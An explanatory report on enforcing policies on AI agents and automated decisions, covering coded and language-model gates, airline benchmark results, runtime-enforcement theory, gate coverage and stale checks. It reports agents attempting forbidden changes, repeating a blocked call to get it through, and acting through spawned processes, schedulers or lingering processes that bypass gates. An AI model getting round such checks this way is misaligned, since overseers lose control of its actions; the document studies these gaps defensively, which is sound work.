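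Ordinary code runs quickly and is easy to read in small amounts, but someone has to write and maintain every rule. Policy languages are less flexible so that computers can analyse the rules. *Cedar* (2024) explains that the language has no general loops or side effects, so evaluation always finishes and gives the same answer for the same request, data and policies. Software can also translate Cedar rules for a solver and prove that two rule sets give the same answer to every possible request. If the welfare agency reorganised its rules, it could prove that the new version would make the same decisions as the old one. But if the old version counted the notice period from the wrong date, the new version would too.

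Other projects prove more. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a specification from the policy, then writes the checking code and a proof that the code meets the specification. Both are in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. This covers much of condition 5, but condition 4 still depends on whether the model understood the policy when it wrote the specification. *Soteria* (2026) verifies an agent's whole plan before any of it runs. It proves that each tool call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible course of events complies with the encoded policy. For example, it could check a plan to send notice, wait and then suspend for a branch that skips the wait. The proof assumes that each tool meets its stated contract, so it would not help if the tool for sending letters reported success but sent nothing.

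The solver in the airline study by Winston and colleagues was exact, but the facts it received were not, because a language model extracted them from the conversation. Translating the policy for the solver was also hard. A language model's first attempts contained syntax errors, and a version with automatic repairs left out essential constraints. A commercial tool produced about 600 lines, including the cancellation rule with the gap. The researchers finished the encoding by hand, partly by running the benchmark and repairing what failed. In the test that followed, the share of data-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes. Because the researchers had tuned the encoding on the same benchmark, 29% may be optimistic for new customers.

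Sometimes a policy's wording is ambiguous, and no checker can settle which reading was intended. Yu and colleagues used a set of reference rules to measure how often an unguarded agent broke an airline's policy. The agent broke it in 66.3% of the calls that changed data, or 36.8% under a more permissive reading of one clause about the customer's confirmation.

A language model can read the policy as written and the whole conversation, so nobody has to translate the policy into code. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a model examines each call that would change data, marks every requirement as met or not met, and passes or blocks the call. Yu and colleagues built their own version of this checker, which made 347 model calls over 250 simulated conversations and lengthened them by 74% on average. Their gate, which uses compiled rules, took microseconds per decision.

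The model may judge better in return for that expense. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared several checkers on the same airline benchmark, with GPT-5.4 as the agent. Some tasks require the agent to refuse a forbidden request, and others to make a permitted change. The table gives the average success rate per attempt.

| Checker | Forbidden request | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
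| ToolGuard (compiled code) | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuard (language model) | 100% | 44.2% |
| PolicyGuide (language model with a workflow graph) | 97.9% | 58.7% |

All three checkers helped the agent refuse, but the agent completed only half as many permitted changes with the coded guards as with none. The comparison covered one set of coded guards and was run by the developers of a rival system. Yu and colleagues' compiled rules improved success on the airline tasks, so coded guards don't have to obstruct the agent this much.

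PolicyGuide's higher figure is partly due to a different method. A model follows the conversation through a graph of the required steps and tells the agent what to do next, which helps most where the order of steps matters. The share of telephone support tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 19% to 61%. But PolicyGuide guides the agent more than it blocks actions. It removes the first unauthorised change, sends the agent a correction and then stops intercepting until the user's next message. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent ignores the correction and immediately repeats the call, the call will go through. Condition 1 then fails, however good the model's judgement is.

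*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of the methods. It implements one policy as a logic program, as hand-written Python and as instructions to a language model. All three versions received the same structured facts about 20 scenarios and classified all 20 correctly. When its explicit rules were removed, the language model got 15 right, with four wrong blocks and one wrong approval. The Python version got 16 right when its rules about combinations of actions were removed, and it approved four forbidden workflows. An example of such a workflow is reading records from a database and then updating a project page on an outside service. Each step is acceptable alone, but together they can carry private data out, so the state that a gate reads has to include the agent's earlier actions.

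There were only twenty scenarios, and the researchers point out that they designed them together with the rules, so the perfect scores mainly show that each version implemented the policy as intended. The losses in accuracy are more informative, because they show that accuracy depended heavily on the policy's content. The format of the policy made no difference as long as it was complete.

The form does affect whether the answer is reproducible. Ravindran and Deochake caution that "determinism is not the same as correctness", and the welfare example shows why both matter. If a coded gate miscounts the notice period, it will miscount it for every claimant in the same position, but an engineer who replays one case can find the fault and then search the log for the others. A language model might miscount for only a few of those claimants, so it could easily harm fewer people, but replaying a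 case might give a different answer from the original.

### What gates achieved in the airline study

Reddy and colleagues tested simple coded gates in the most detail. They ran the 50 tasks of the airline benchmark five times each with GPT-4o mini, the small, older model whose failures mostly produced no error message. They then repeated the runs with four gates: the gates for cancellations and baggage, one that blocked changes to the number of passengers, and one that blocked changes to records the agent had not yet read.

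With gates, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). A replication with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of the tasks in all five attempts, up from 8% without gates.

Most of the improvement came from tasks in which a gate blocked something. On those 26 tasks, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Ungated agents handled it correctly in at most one of 16 attempts, and gated agents in all 16, because the gate relied on the booking record, not the customer's claims.

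All of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 5% of the baggage gate's were. When the researchers removed gates one at a time from a larger set of five, removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate. Removing any of the others raised it, even the passenger gate, whose nine blocks were all correct. An agent blocked from a forbidden action may not find the permitted one, so a gate can make only correct blocks and still not help to finish the task.

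With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model that has since been superseded, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of the 250 runs, so this model still attempted changes that the gates' rules forbade. The researchers treat the improvement as suggestive because they did not replicate it and its confidence interval starts at 0.4 points. Three tasks in which gates intervened went worse than before.

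They also tested gates where they expected no benefit. In a retail benchmark whose tools already reject forbidden calls, success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 runs. The difference could be chance, although a bug in one gate had also blocked some corrected calls. On a general benchmark for tool use, where bad calls usually produce an error, the gate blocked nothing in 200 entries and success changed little, from 52.5% to 51.0%. These gates seem to be useful where the tool would otherwise carry out a forbidden instruction without returning an error. The size of the benefit depends on how often that happens, and it was 30 points on eight tasks chosen for such violations.

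These results measure whether the agent finished its task, not whether each approved call was permitted. A call goes ahead unless one of the four gates blocks it, and the gates fail open. An approval therefore shows little about compliance with the many airline rules that the gates do not cover. Even with the gates, 58% of runs failed.

Reddy and colleagues list further limits. They found only one benchmark where the gates helped, and they tested the gates on the same tasks they had written them for. The replication repeated those tasks in new runs. Each block also came with a reason, which may have helped the agent as much as the block did. They also did not test whether stating the same rules forcefully in the agent's instructions would have worked as well. That probably would not have helped with the deceptive customer, since the agent there was wrong about the facts rather than the rule.

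## Which requirements can be checked before an action

The airline gates worked because the booking record already contained the information they needed when the agent made its call. A rule is state-decidable if the proposed action and the data the gate can read are enough to determine whether the action complies. The welfare agency's notice period is state-decidable. The duty to send a written decision within 14 days after the suspension is not, because the letter may not exist yet. A ban on sex discrimination and the word "undue" in "undue hardship" are difficult for a different reason.

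### What blocking alone can enforce

The theory starts from the trace, the sequence of steps in one run of a system. The trace of a welfare case might be a notice on 2 May, a hardship finding on 15 May, a suspension on 20 May, and a written decision on 1 June. A requirement sorts traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

Some requirements are safety properties, which means that every unacceptable trace goes wrong at a definite step and nothing afterwards can repair it. Let P be the set of acceptable traces, and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of a trace σ. Then P is a safety property if, for every σ,

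σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ P

In words, every unacceptable σ has a beginning that no continuation τ can make acceptable. "No suspension without prior notice" is a safety property, because once the agency has suspended someone without notice, no later letter can change that. "The agency eventually sends a written decision" is not a safety property, because the agency could always still send one. Computer scientists call it a liveness property.

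Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that follow one run step by step and can only halt it. These monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor of this kind has access to a single trace, so the requirement must be one that a trace meets or breaks by itself. It has no information about later steps, and the run could end at any moment, so it cannot allow an unacceptable beginning that later steps might correct. If it rejects a trace, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Together, these conditions define a safety property. Most gates can reject a single step and let the system try another, but this does not expand what they can enforce.

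Schneider describes these monitors as automata, which consist of states and permitted moves between them. One of the examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The rule "no suspension without prior notice" needs an automaton of the same size:

```
start --> [ NO NOTICE ] ------ send notice ------> [ NOTICE SENT ]
            stays here on                            stays here on
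            any other step                           any step,
            except "suspend"                         including "suspend"
```

In the left-hand state the automaton has no move for "suspend", so the gate blocks that step. Sending the notice moves the automaton to the right-hand state, where it accepts a suspension. If every suspension needs a fresh notice, the programmers can make "suspend" lead back to the left-hand state. To track the 14 days, they can add a counter that goes up by one each day. The label "suspend" has to cover every operation that stops a payment, including setting the amount to zero.

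Schneider's limit applies to enforcing a requirement exactly, but a gate can always enforce a stricter safety property instead. For example, it could guarantee that every suspended person gets a written decision by blocking each suspension until the letter has gone out. This would also delay suspensions that the law allows to take effect immediately.

### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied a more powerful monitor, which they call an edit automaton, that can suppress actions the system requests and insert actions it did not request. It can therefore hold back a series of actions while the system carries on as if they had taken effect, and release them once the whole series is acceptable. Databases handle bank transfers similarly, so that money never leaves one account without reaching the other.

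Suppose the law required a written decision for every suspension, issued before or after it. A trace with only the suspension is unacceptable, but adding the written decision repairs it, so the requirement is not a safety property. An edit automaton can still enforce it by holding the suspension until the system produces the written decision and then releasing both.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce a large class of requirements called infinite renewal properties, provided that a program can check them and doing nothing is acceptable. Under such a requirement, an endless trace is acceptable exactly when it keeps reaching points where everything so far is acceptable. At those points, the monitor can release the actions it has held back. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the requirement that a system that does anything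 must eventually perform an audit.

Overlapping cases can fall outside this class. Suppose the agency always suspends the next person before sending the previous person's letter. Every letter may eventually go out, but at least one is always outstanding, so a single automaton for the whole agency could never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same pattern in a program that opens and closes resources. The agency could avoid the problem by running a separate automaton for each claimant.

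A monitor also cannot hold back an action if the check depends on the outside world's response to it. For example, it cannot wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send the email. The welfare gate likewise cannot withhold the notice to find out whether the claimant would have appealed. A delay can also change an action's effect, so the gate would have to check a suspension again before releasing it.

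### Two deadlines of 14 days

Blocking cannot enforce every safety property either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation cannot be undone, but the monitor cannot stop time from passing. If the limit were a number of program steps, halting the program would prevent the violation.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives a general test for whether a monitor can enforce a requirement by blocking actions. It separates actions that the monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. The monitor can enforce the requirement only if every violation happens at a step it can prevent. For requirements that a finite automaton can describe, a program can check this condition in advance and, if it holds, construct the monitor.

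The paper illustrates the test with two rules about a period of three time units. One forbids any login for three units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking logins. The other requires a delivery within three units of a request. A monitor cannot enforce this rule by blocking, because the violation happens when the clock ticks for the fourth time, and a monitor cannot block the clock. The welfare agency's two deadlines differ in the same way.

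| | Notice at least 14 days before the suspension | Written decision within 14 days after it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in the example | Notice on 2 May, so no suspension before 16 May | Suspension on 20 May, so a letter by 3 June |
| Step that breaks the rule | A suspension before 16 May | The end of 3 June with no letter sent |
| Can the gate prevent that step? | Yes, by blocking the suspension | No |

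Halting the whole system on 3 June would only make matters worse, since it might also stop the letter. The gate can meet the second deadline only if it can send the letter itself. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) classifies actions by whether the monitor can block them and whether it can perform them. This scheme applies to the welfare gate as follows.

| | The gate can block it | The gate cannot block it |
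|---|---|---|
| **The gate can perform it** | Sending the written decision | Adding a delay before a suspension |
| **The gate cannot perform it** | Suspending the payment | An appeal by the claimant, or the passing of a day |

Software that acts by itself before a deadline now exists. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for it, and *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025) describes how such software can delete a person's data within 30 days of a request even if the application does nothing. Sending a letter is harder than deleting data because the letter has to contain the decision and the reasons. The agency could set the gate to allow the suspension only once it has a finished letter, and to send that letter if nobody else has done so by 3 June.

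The power to perform actions needs limits. Basin and colleagues point out that software could satisfy the rule "no processing without consent" by recording a consent whenever processing occurs. The log would then comply although nobody had freely agreed to anything. For the same reason, the welfare gate must never be able to enter a finding of no hardship.

### Requirements that compare runs

Suppose the law requires that the agency would have made the same decision if the person's sex had been different. The trace of a woman's suspension contains her income, the dates and the outcome, but not what the system would have done with the same file for a man. Schneider had raised this problem for information flow. Whether one value in a program influences another depends partly on what the second value would be in other possible runs, so it can't be determined from a single run. Michael Clarkson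 and Schneider later introduced the term "hyperproperties" for requirements on whole sets of traces.

To check such a requirement, the agency needs more than a record of what happened. If the decision program always gives the same output for the same input, the agency can run it again with the sex field changed and compare the results. It could do this before every suspension. But the rest of the file would stay the same, and a statistical model may respond to any mention of maternity leave there.

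The agency could also forbid the system from reading the sex field. This is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it by blocking the read. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule that implies the desired one. The rule about the sex field is not strict enough to keep information about a person's sex from the system, because a first name or a work history can reveal it.

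A running tally of outcomes is easier to check, since the agency's whole history counts as one long trace. Suppose the system has reviewed 1,000 women and 1,000 men and has suspended 60 of the women (6%) and 40 of the men (4%). Suspending one more of these women would raise the gap to 2.1 percentage points, and the gate could block it if the agency's policy allows a gap of at most two points. To keep the tally, the gate would need reports on everyone the system reviews, including those it never proposes to suspend.

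Enforcing the tally this way would break the rule about individual decisions, because the gate would block the suspension of a woman's payment but allow it for a man in the same circumstances. It would be better to pause all suspensions while somebody investigates the gap, because the tally cannot identify its cause. More of the women in the example may have had incomes above the limit.

Data minimisation, the GDPR's principle that an organisation may use only the data it needs for its purpose, also involves a comparison, because a piece of data is necessary only if the organisation could not have achieved its purpose without it. Basin and colleagues class the principle among those that no software can enforce by observing individual runs.

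### Standards such as "undue hardship"

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) bases the distinction on when the law's content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while whoever judges the act settles the content of a standard afterwards. The distinction doesn't depend on how complicated the law is, since a rule can be very detailed. In the welfare law, the income limit of 1,200 euros is a rule and "undue hardship" is a standard.

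A gate checks an action before it happens, so someone or something has to decide by then what the standard requires. The agency can replace the standard with a proxy, ask a language model to apply it, or refer each case to a person.

Suppose the gate uses savings as a proxy and blocks a suspension if the claimant has less than 1,000 euros. This check is quick, repeatable and easy to explain. However, it is overinclusive because it protects someone with 200 euros who lives rent-free with relatives, and underinclusive because it doesn't protect someone with 1,500 euros who has to pay for a funeral. Replacing "proportionate" is even harder, because a suspension is proportionate only if a milder measure would not have been enough. The gate could block suspensions over small overpayments, but it would not check whether the person could have repaid a large one in instalments.

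In *Making Web Applications GDPR Compliant*, Kalinowski, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested a proxy for data minimisation in RuleKeeper, a framework for web applications. Developers using RuleKeeper list the maximum data that each purpose may use. The researchers listed only the email address for marketing, and RuleKeeper blocked a marketing query for users' complete records. But if developers listed more data than a purpose needs, RuleKeeper would allow the excess.

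A language model could read the whole file and take the funeral into account. But what counts as hardship would then depend on the model's output at the time of the check, so claimants could not find it out in advance, and two similar files might get different answers. The agency could measure how often the model agrees with experienced caseworkers, but caseworkers will disagree with each other in hard cases, so it would be unclear which of them the model should match.

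A caseworker can telephone the claimant and ask about circumstances that nobody has recorded. The agency in the example chose this option, so the gate applies a state-decidable rule that checks whether a finding exists, who signed it and how old it is. The main drawback is the caseworkers' time. At 20 minutes a case, 500 suspensions a day would occupy about 21 caseworkers full-time, and that workload encourages people to approve suspensions without looking closely. Claimants who contest a suspension would still have a right to human intervention by the agency.

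These methods can work together. A strict proxy could clear claimants who have more than 10,000 euros in savings and no dependants, and the gate could refer everyone else to a caseworker. Some cleared claimants might still suffer undue hardship, but probably far fewer than if a proxy had to decide every case.

### How much of the GDPR a program can enforce

Researchers have tried to make a whole law enforceable by software, and the GDPR is the best-studied example. In *Monitoring the GDPR* (2019), Arfelt, Basin and Debois sorted its 99 articles. They classed 47 as having no bearing on whether a particular organisation complies, because those articles deal with matters such as supervisory authorities, and another 33 as concerning how an organisation runs itself rather than what its computer systems do. Others, including Article 22 on automated decisions, need interpretation. The researchers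 could write only parts of eight articles as logical formulas.

Even these formulas cover less than the law requires. Like the welfare gate, the software can record a claimed legal ground but cannot determine whether that ground is valid. It can check that the organisation sent a message, but usually cannot check whether the contents comply.

Arfelt and colleagues used their formulas to find violations, while Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Enforcing the GDPR* (2023), built a system that prevents them. It covers the use of data for purposes the person has agreed to, and the rights to access, correct and erase data and to restrict or object to its use. The system can block a use of data and carry out an erasure or correction itself. It can observe but not control people's requests and the organisation's claims of legal grounds.

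The GDPR's deadline for erasure combines a standard ("without undue delay") with a rule (within a month at the latest). Hublet and colleagues wrote one formula that erases the data at once and another that erases it after any chosen period of up to 30 days. Both meet the one-month limit, but the researchers think immediate erasure may be closer to the spirit of the law. It works well as a strict proxy for "without undue delay" because erasing data sooner than necessary usually harms nobody. "Undue hardship" has no equally harmless proxy, because blocking every doubtful suspension would mean continuing to pay people who are no longer entitled.

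In May 2023, 66% of the violations on a public tracker of GDPR fines involved articles that the system at least partly addresses. Hublet and colleagues present this as a rough maximum, and it includes articles for which the system offers only a technical starting point. Security of processing, which they left out as a separate problem, appeared in 22% of cases. Data minimisation appeared in 10% and time limits on data storage in 9%, and they consider both generally impossible to monitor.

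Kalinowski and colleagues later tested the system against 16 requirements they had selected with a legal expert, excluding any that depended on human judgement. They judged that it fully enforced five. It failed to enforce purpose limitation, the principle that an organisation may not reuse data for an unrelated purpose, although its main formula refers to purposes. When a user agreed to marketing on a web form, the accompanying browser extension by default recorded that consent for every field on the form. The formula then allowed marketing uses of data that the organisation had collected for something else.

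Speed was a smaller obstacle. In the developers' own tests, requests that showed a fixed number of records took less than 75 milliseconds. But the software crashed when Kalinowski and colleagues tried it with several users at once.

In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) set out what a formal version of a law needs. It must be enforceable and faithful to the law, the system must be able to report and control the relevant actions, and both lawyers and programmers must be able to understand the formulas. Software can check enforceability, but human experts must check the other requirements.

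They then examined an existing formula for Article 7(1), under which an organisation that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. Legal experts had validated the formula, but it imposed the duty only if the person consented at the same moment as the organisation processed the data. If an organisation obtained consent on Monday and used the data on Tuesday, the formula would not have required it to demonstrate consent. The researchers corrected the timing by adding the operator "once", which means "now or at some earlier time". They made this correction without legal experts, and they argue that lawyers and programmers must work together to assess compliance.

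## Actions and facts the gate does not see

The 14-day notice rule is easy to check in advance, but only for suspensions that reach the gate. Suppose the payment system recorded 500 suspensions in May, and the gate's log contains an "allow" for 470 of them. Path coverage, the share of a system's actions that pass through the gate, is 94%. The gate provides no evidence about whether the other 30 suspensions were lawful. They may have bypassed it because an employee changed the database directly, or because nobody connected the gate to an older program that stops payments when a claimant's bank account closes.

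The agency can work out this figure only by comparing the log with a record that the gate did not write. The log alone would show 470 suspensions and 470 approvals, so coverage would look complete.

A reference monitor has to run on every attempted action, but many gates for AI agents do so only if developers remember to connect each tool. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) notes that a gate built as a wrapper, which is code placed around the agent's tools, covers only the tools that developers route through it. The operating system can enforce the route instead, by controlling which network connections a tool's process can make, so that coverage doesn't depend on developers' memory. This is enough for actions that take effect over a network, such as sending emails and taking payments, but actions that take effect through local files need a further control.

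*ZeroGate* (2026) requires the gate to check every route included in a coverage claim, including retries and background programs, before the action takes effect. Developers must leave uncovered routes out of the claim. Many organisations first run a gate in a trial mode that records its decisions without enforcing them. A trial can reveal a tool that nobody connected, but it cannot show that the gate would have stopped anything, so the agency would have to test the real connections again when it switched to blocking.

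### Where the gate sits

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 kinds of path by which an AI agent can act and compares them with eight arrangements used in practice. One arrangement has no gate. Three use a gateway, a separate program between the agent and its tools. Three put the check inside the agent's own software, and one puts it in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The table shows how many paths each of four arrangements should always check. Whether some other paths are checked depends on how an organisation sets up the system.

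| Position of the check | Paths checked, out of 15 | What the check can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tools reached over the web | 1 | The content of the request |
| Gateway that also handles tools on the same machine | 3 | The content of the request |
| Inside the agent's software | 5 | The tool's arguments and, in some designs, its name and the session |
| Kernel | 13 | File names, network addresses and the history of processes |

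Five kinds of action bypass every arrangement of checks outside the kernel: operations that a tool's code performs directly on files or the network, requests through a helper program on the same machine, jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler, processes that keep running after the tool call ends, and requests that a tool server sends back to the agent. Combining a gateway with a check inside the agent's software does not help, because these actions pass through neither. A kernel-level check catches a scheduled job only if the check monitors the operation that the job eventually performs.

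To test this analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran the same 15 actions under each arrangement. They replayed the actions from a script, so no language model could vary them, and a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. Before each run, they confirmed that the gate refused a forbidden test action, because a gate that was still starting up would have appeared to have poor coverage. They then compared the gate's records with the sensor's and classed each action as checked, bypassed, or prevented by something other than the gate's rules, such as a general block on network traffic.

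A gateway and a check inside the agent's software together covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and starting programs, took effect unchecked. The kernel-level gate checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. A gate's position in the kernel therefore determines only the most it can check, since developers still have to attach the check to each type of operation. Together, the two arrangements would have left one of the 15 actions unchecked.

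The evidence is limited because the 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, including only one of the five that escape every arrangement outside the kernel. The rest of the analysis comes from studying the designs. The researchers drew up the list of paths with help from two AI models, and it may be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues caution that "checked" means only that an action reached a gate, which may have decided wrongly.

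A check in the kernel covers more actions but has less information about each. If the welfare system sent an instruction to the payment server, a kernel-level gate could record which program opened the connection and to which network address. The record would look much the same for a suspension as for a change of address, so the gate could not count the days since the notice. But it could block every program except one from connecting to the payment server, and the agency could place its main gate in front of that program. The kernel-level rule would not have to include any welfare law, and the main gate would get the case number and date it needs. Neither gate would check what an employee did directly on the payment server.

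### Tool calls compared with the operating system

The kernel-level gate in those runs was ActPlane, which enforces rules about files, programs and network connections. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with three systems that check only tool calls. One uses a language model to reach a verdict, one matches text patterns, and one tracks where data came from.

The researchers took 38 rules from the instruction files of software projects, such as one requiring the agent to run the tests before saving a version of the code. For each rule, they generated five recordings of an agent at work. In two the agent complied, and in three it broke the rule, once directly through a tool call and twice through a program that the tool call started. They replayed the 190 recordings under each system and let the agent continue for a few steps. A language model then judged whether the outcome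 was correct, meaning that the agent corrected a violation or finished compliant work without wrongful interference.

| | ActPlane | The three tool-call systems |
|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 77.2% | 34–40% |
| Correct outcomes | 75.8% | 45–49% |
| Violations left uncorrected, out of 114 | 28 | 70–76 |
| Compliant runs wrongly obstructed, out of 76 | 18 | 24–28 |

All the systems did about equally well on direct violations. ActPlane's lead came mainly from indirect ones, where the forbidden operation happened inside another program and the tool call looked harmless. This is good evidence that path coverage matters, but the researchers chose indirect violations to test this weakness, so the gap would be smaller for an agent that rarely acts through other programs.

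The share of correct outcomes also depends on how well the gate explains its refusals. Without explanations, the same kernel-level engine detected nearly as many violations (75.4%), but correct outcomes fell to 53.7% because agents given only a generic refusal often failed to find the permitted way to do the task.

A second test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. Without a gate, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Some of the 28 misses were harmful messages and others involved the content of files, neither of which ActPlane checks. The rest were changes inside a separate service, such as a database. Suspending a payment is also a change of this kind, so a kernel-level gate on the agent's machine would probably not detect it.

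Checking many rules also requires information that the operating system does not have. Zheng, Wu and colleagues found 1,361 rules in the instruction files of 64 projects. They judged that software could observe compliance with 83% of them, counting rules that require reading the content of files. Only 26.4% of the observable rules stated everything a check would need. The others left out details such as which command runs "the full test suite".

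ActPlane can block an operation in advance, stop the program after the operation, or only send the agent advice. When a language model translated 607 of the rules for ActPlane, 29% of the resulting clauses blocked operations in advance, 5% stopped the program afterwards, and 66% only gave advice. An organisation that wants to justify an action before it takes effect needs clauses that block in advance. ActPlane slowed the test workloads by only 1.9% to 8.4%.

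### Records that are wrong from the start

A gate that covers every path still depends on its records. In 2025 the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended Child Benefit for thousands of families because travel data suggested that they had moved abroad. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the data recorded passengers' intention to travel, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. The data also missed some returns, such as those of people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland and over the land border.

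HMRC knew that travel data could not prove where somebody lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked the UK's payroll records for signs of continuing employment, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. Those staff were not available when HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025. HMRC considered the payroll check too complicated for temporary staff to do at the start, so it moved the check to the end. It then opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended each person's payments as soon as the enquiry began.

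Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, reported the results up to late July 2026 in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. Of about 23,700 people whose cases HMRC had closed, about 14,400 had been eligible for the benefit all along. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 had been eligible.

HMRC's process was not a gate in the sense used here, but a gate that checked the same travel data would not have prevented these mistakes. It would have confirmed that the records showed a long absence and allowed the suspension. Repeating the check just before the payment stopped would have given the same result.

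A second source can help if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Payroll records can show that a person works in the UK whatever the airline data show, though they do not cover self-employed people. The payroll check's effect is hard to measure. Ineligible people made up 54% of the investigated matches in the pilot and 38% in the expanded scheme, but the National Audit Office warns that the two are difficult to compare. HMRC attributes the difference to its decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without further documents.

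HMRC also did not notice a change in the data until after the expanded scheme had begun, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as before. The pilot data covered absences in the previous 12 months, while the data for the expanded scheme went back five years. A gate that checked only the format would also have accepted the five-year data. The agency could reduce this risk by labelling each record with the period it covers and having the gate block any record with the wrong period.

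When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it restored the payroll check at the start and gave people a month to prove their eligibility before suspending anything. In the welfare example, the gate uses the 14 days' notice only as a date to subtract, but the notice can similarly give the claimant a chance to correct an income figure that the gate would otherwise accept.

### Facts that change after the check

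Other records are correct when the gate reads them but out of date when the action takes effect. The time between the two is the check-use gap. For example, the gate checks a claimant's record at noon, the claimant appeals on the agency's website at three o'clock, and the payment stops at midnight. The suspension is a false negative, even though the gate's log accurately describes the situation at noon.

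The unopened appeal in the mail room is a different problem, because the register was already wrong at noon. To fix that, the agency would have to open its post faster or scan letters on arrival. For the appeal made at three o'clock, it has to shorten or close the gap between the check and the action.

The risk of an unlawful suspension depends heavily on the length of the gap. Suppose one claimant in 50 appeals during any two-week period, appeals arrive evenly, and the agency suspends 500 payments a day. With a gap of 12 hours, the chance that an appeal arrives during it is 0.02 × 0.5/14, or about 0.07% per suspension, which would mean an unlawful suspension roughly every three days. With a gap of one second, it would happen about once in 330 years. Real appeals probably cluster around the date of the suspension, when people realise what is about to happen, so unlawful suspensions would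 be more frequent than calculated here.

Two approved actions can also invalidate each other. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, gives the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Each request is checked against the 9 credits already spent and would bring the total to 10, so both transfers go ahead and the team ends up at 11. Both decisions are correct given the figures used. Locking the two accounts would not help, because the conflict is over the shared budget.

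Peng requires every action to be permissible given the state of the system immediately before the action takes effect. A single lock for the whole system would achieve this by letting only one action at a time go from check to effect, but unrelated actions would have to queue. It is more efficient to lock only the facts that a decision depends on, such as the team's budget or one claimant's case.

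### Testing the condition when the change is made

A database can test a condition and make a change in a single step. For the welfare payment, the instruction could look like this:

```
set status = "suspended"
where case = 4711
  and open_appeals = 0
```

If the case record shows an open appeal when the database runs this instruction, the instruction changes nothing. It does not rely on an earlier check that could be out of date.

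Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this approach on sixteen system administration operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting a file or granting someone a role. In one, an agent prepares to release a data snapshot, which it may do only if the snapshot has passed validation. Before the release, another program changes the record. The change might be a routine audit entry, which doesn't affect whether the release is safe, or a failed validation, which makes it unsafe. Either change raises the record's version number from 17 to 18.

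The researchers first forced such changes to occur between a separate check and the write, when the database saves the update. Unsafe writes then made up 45.5% of all attempts, the same share as with no check. They also tested three guards that make their comparison as part of the write. None permitted an unsafe write in 3,520 attempts, provided the stated conditions covered the danger. The guards differed in how often they blocked a write after a harmless change.

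| The guard blocks the write if | Harmless changes blocked | Attempts completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version number has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A stated condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

The 45.5% figure does not estimate how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes and timed them to fall in the gap between check and write. When other programs made changes at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with a separate check produced unsafe writes, compared with up to 66% of attempts without any check. A separate check therefore removes most of the danger if it comes immediately before the write, but offers much less protection if hours pass in between, as when a check at noon precedes a suspension at midnight.

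The third guard has the best results in the table, but its success depends on somebody having stated the right conditions. The researchers added five dangers that the conditions did not cover, including an approval that had expired and a file that another program had started to use. The third guard let all five through every time. The two cruder guards blocked three of the five, because those three had altered the record itself. An agency that is confident in its list of conditions should therefore have its guard test them. If it is less sure, and can tolerate many unnecessary blocks, checking a version number offers some protection against changes that nobody thought of.

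One of those five dangers resembles the appeal in the welfare example. A program may delete a file only if nothing refers to it, but the references are in a different table from the file. When the delete instruction included a check for references, it worked if another program had already saved its reference. The check failed in all 100 trials in which the deletion overlapped with the saving of a reference, because the database used a snapshot of the data from before the reference was saved. The problem disappeared when both programs had to lock the file's record before doing anything else.

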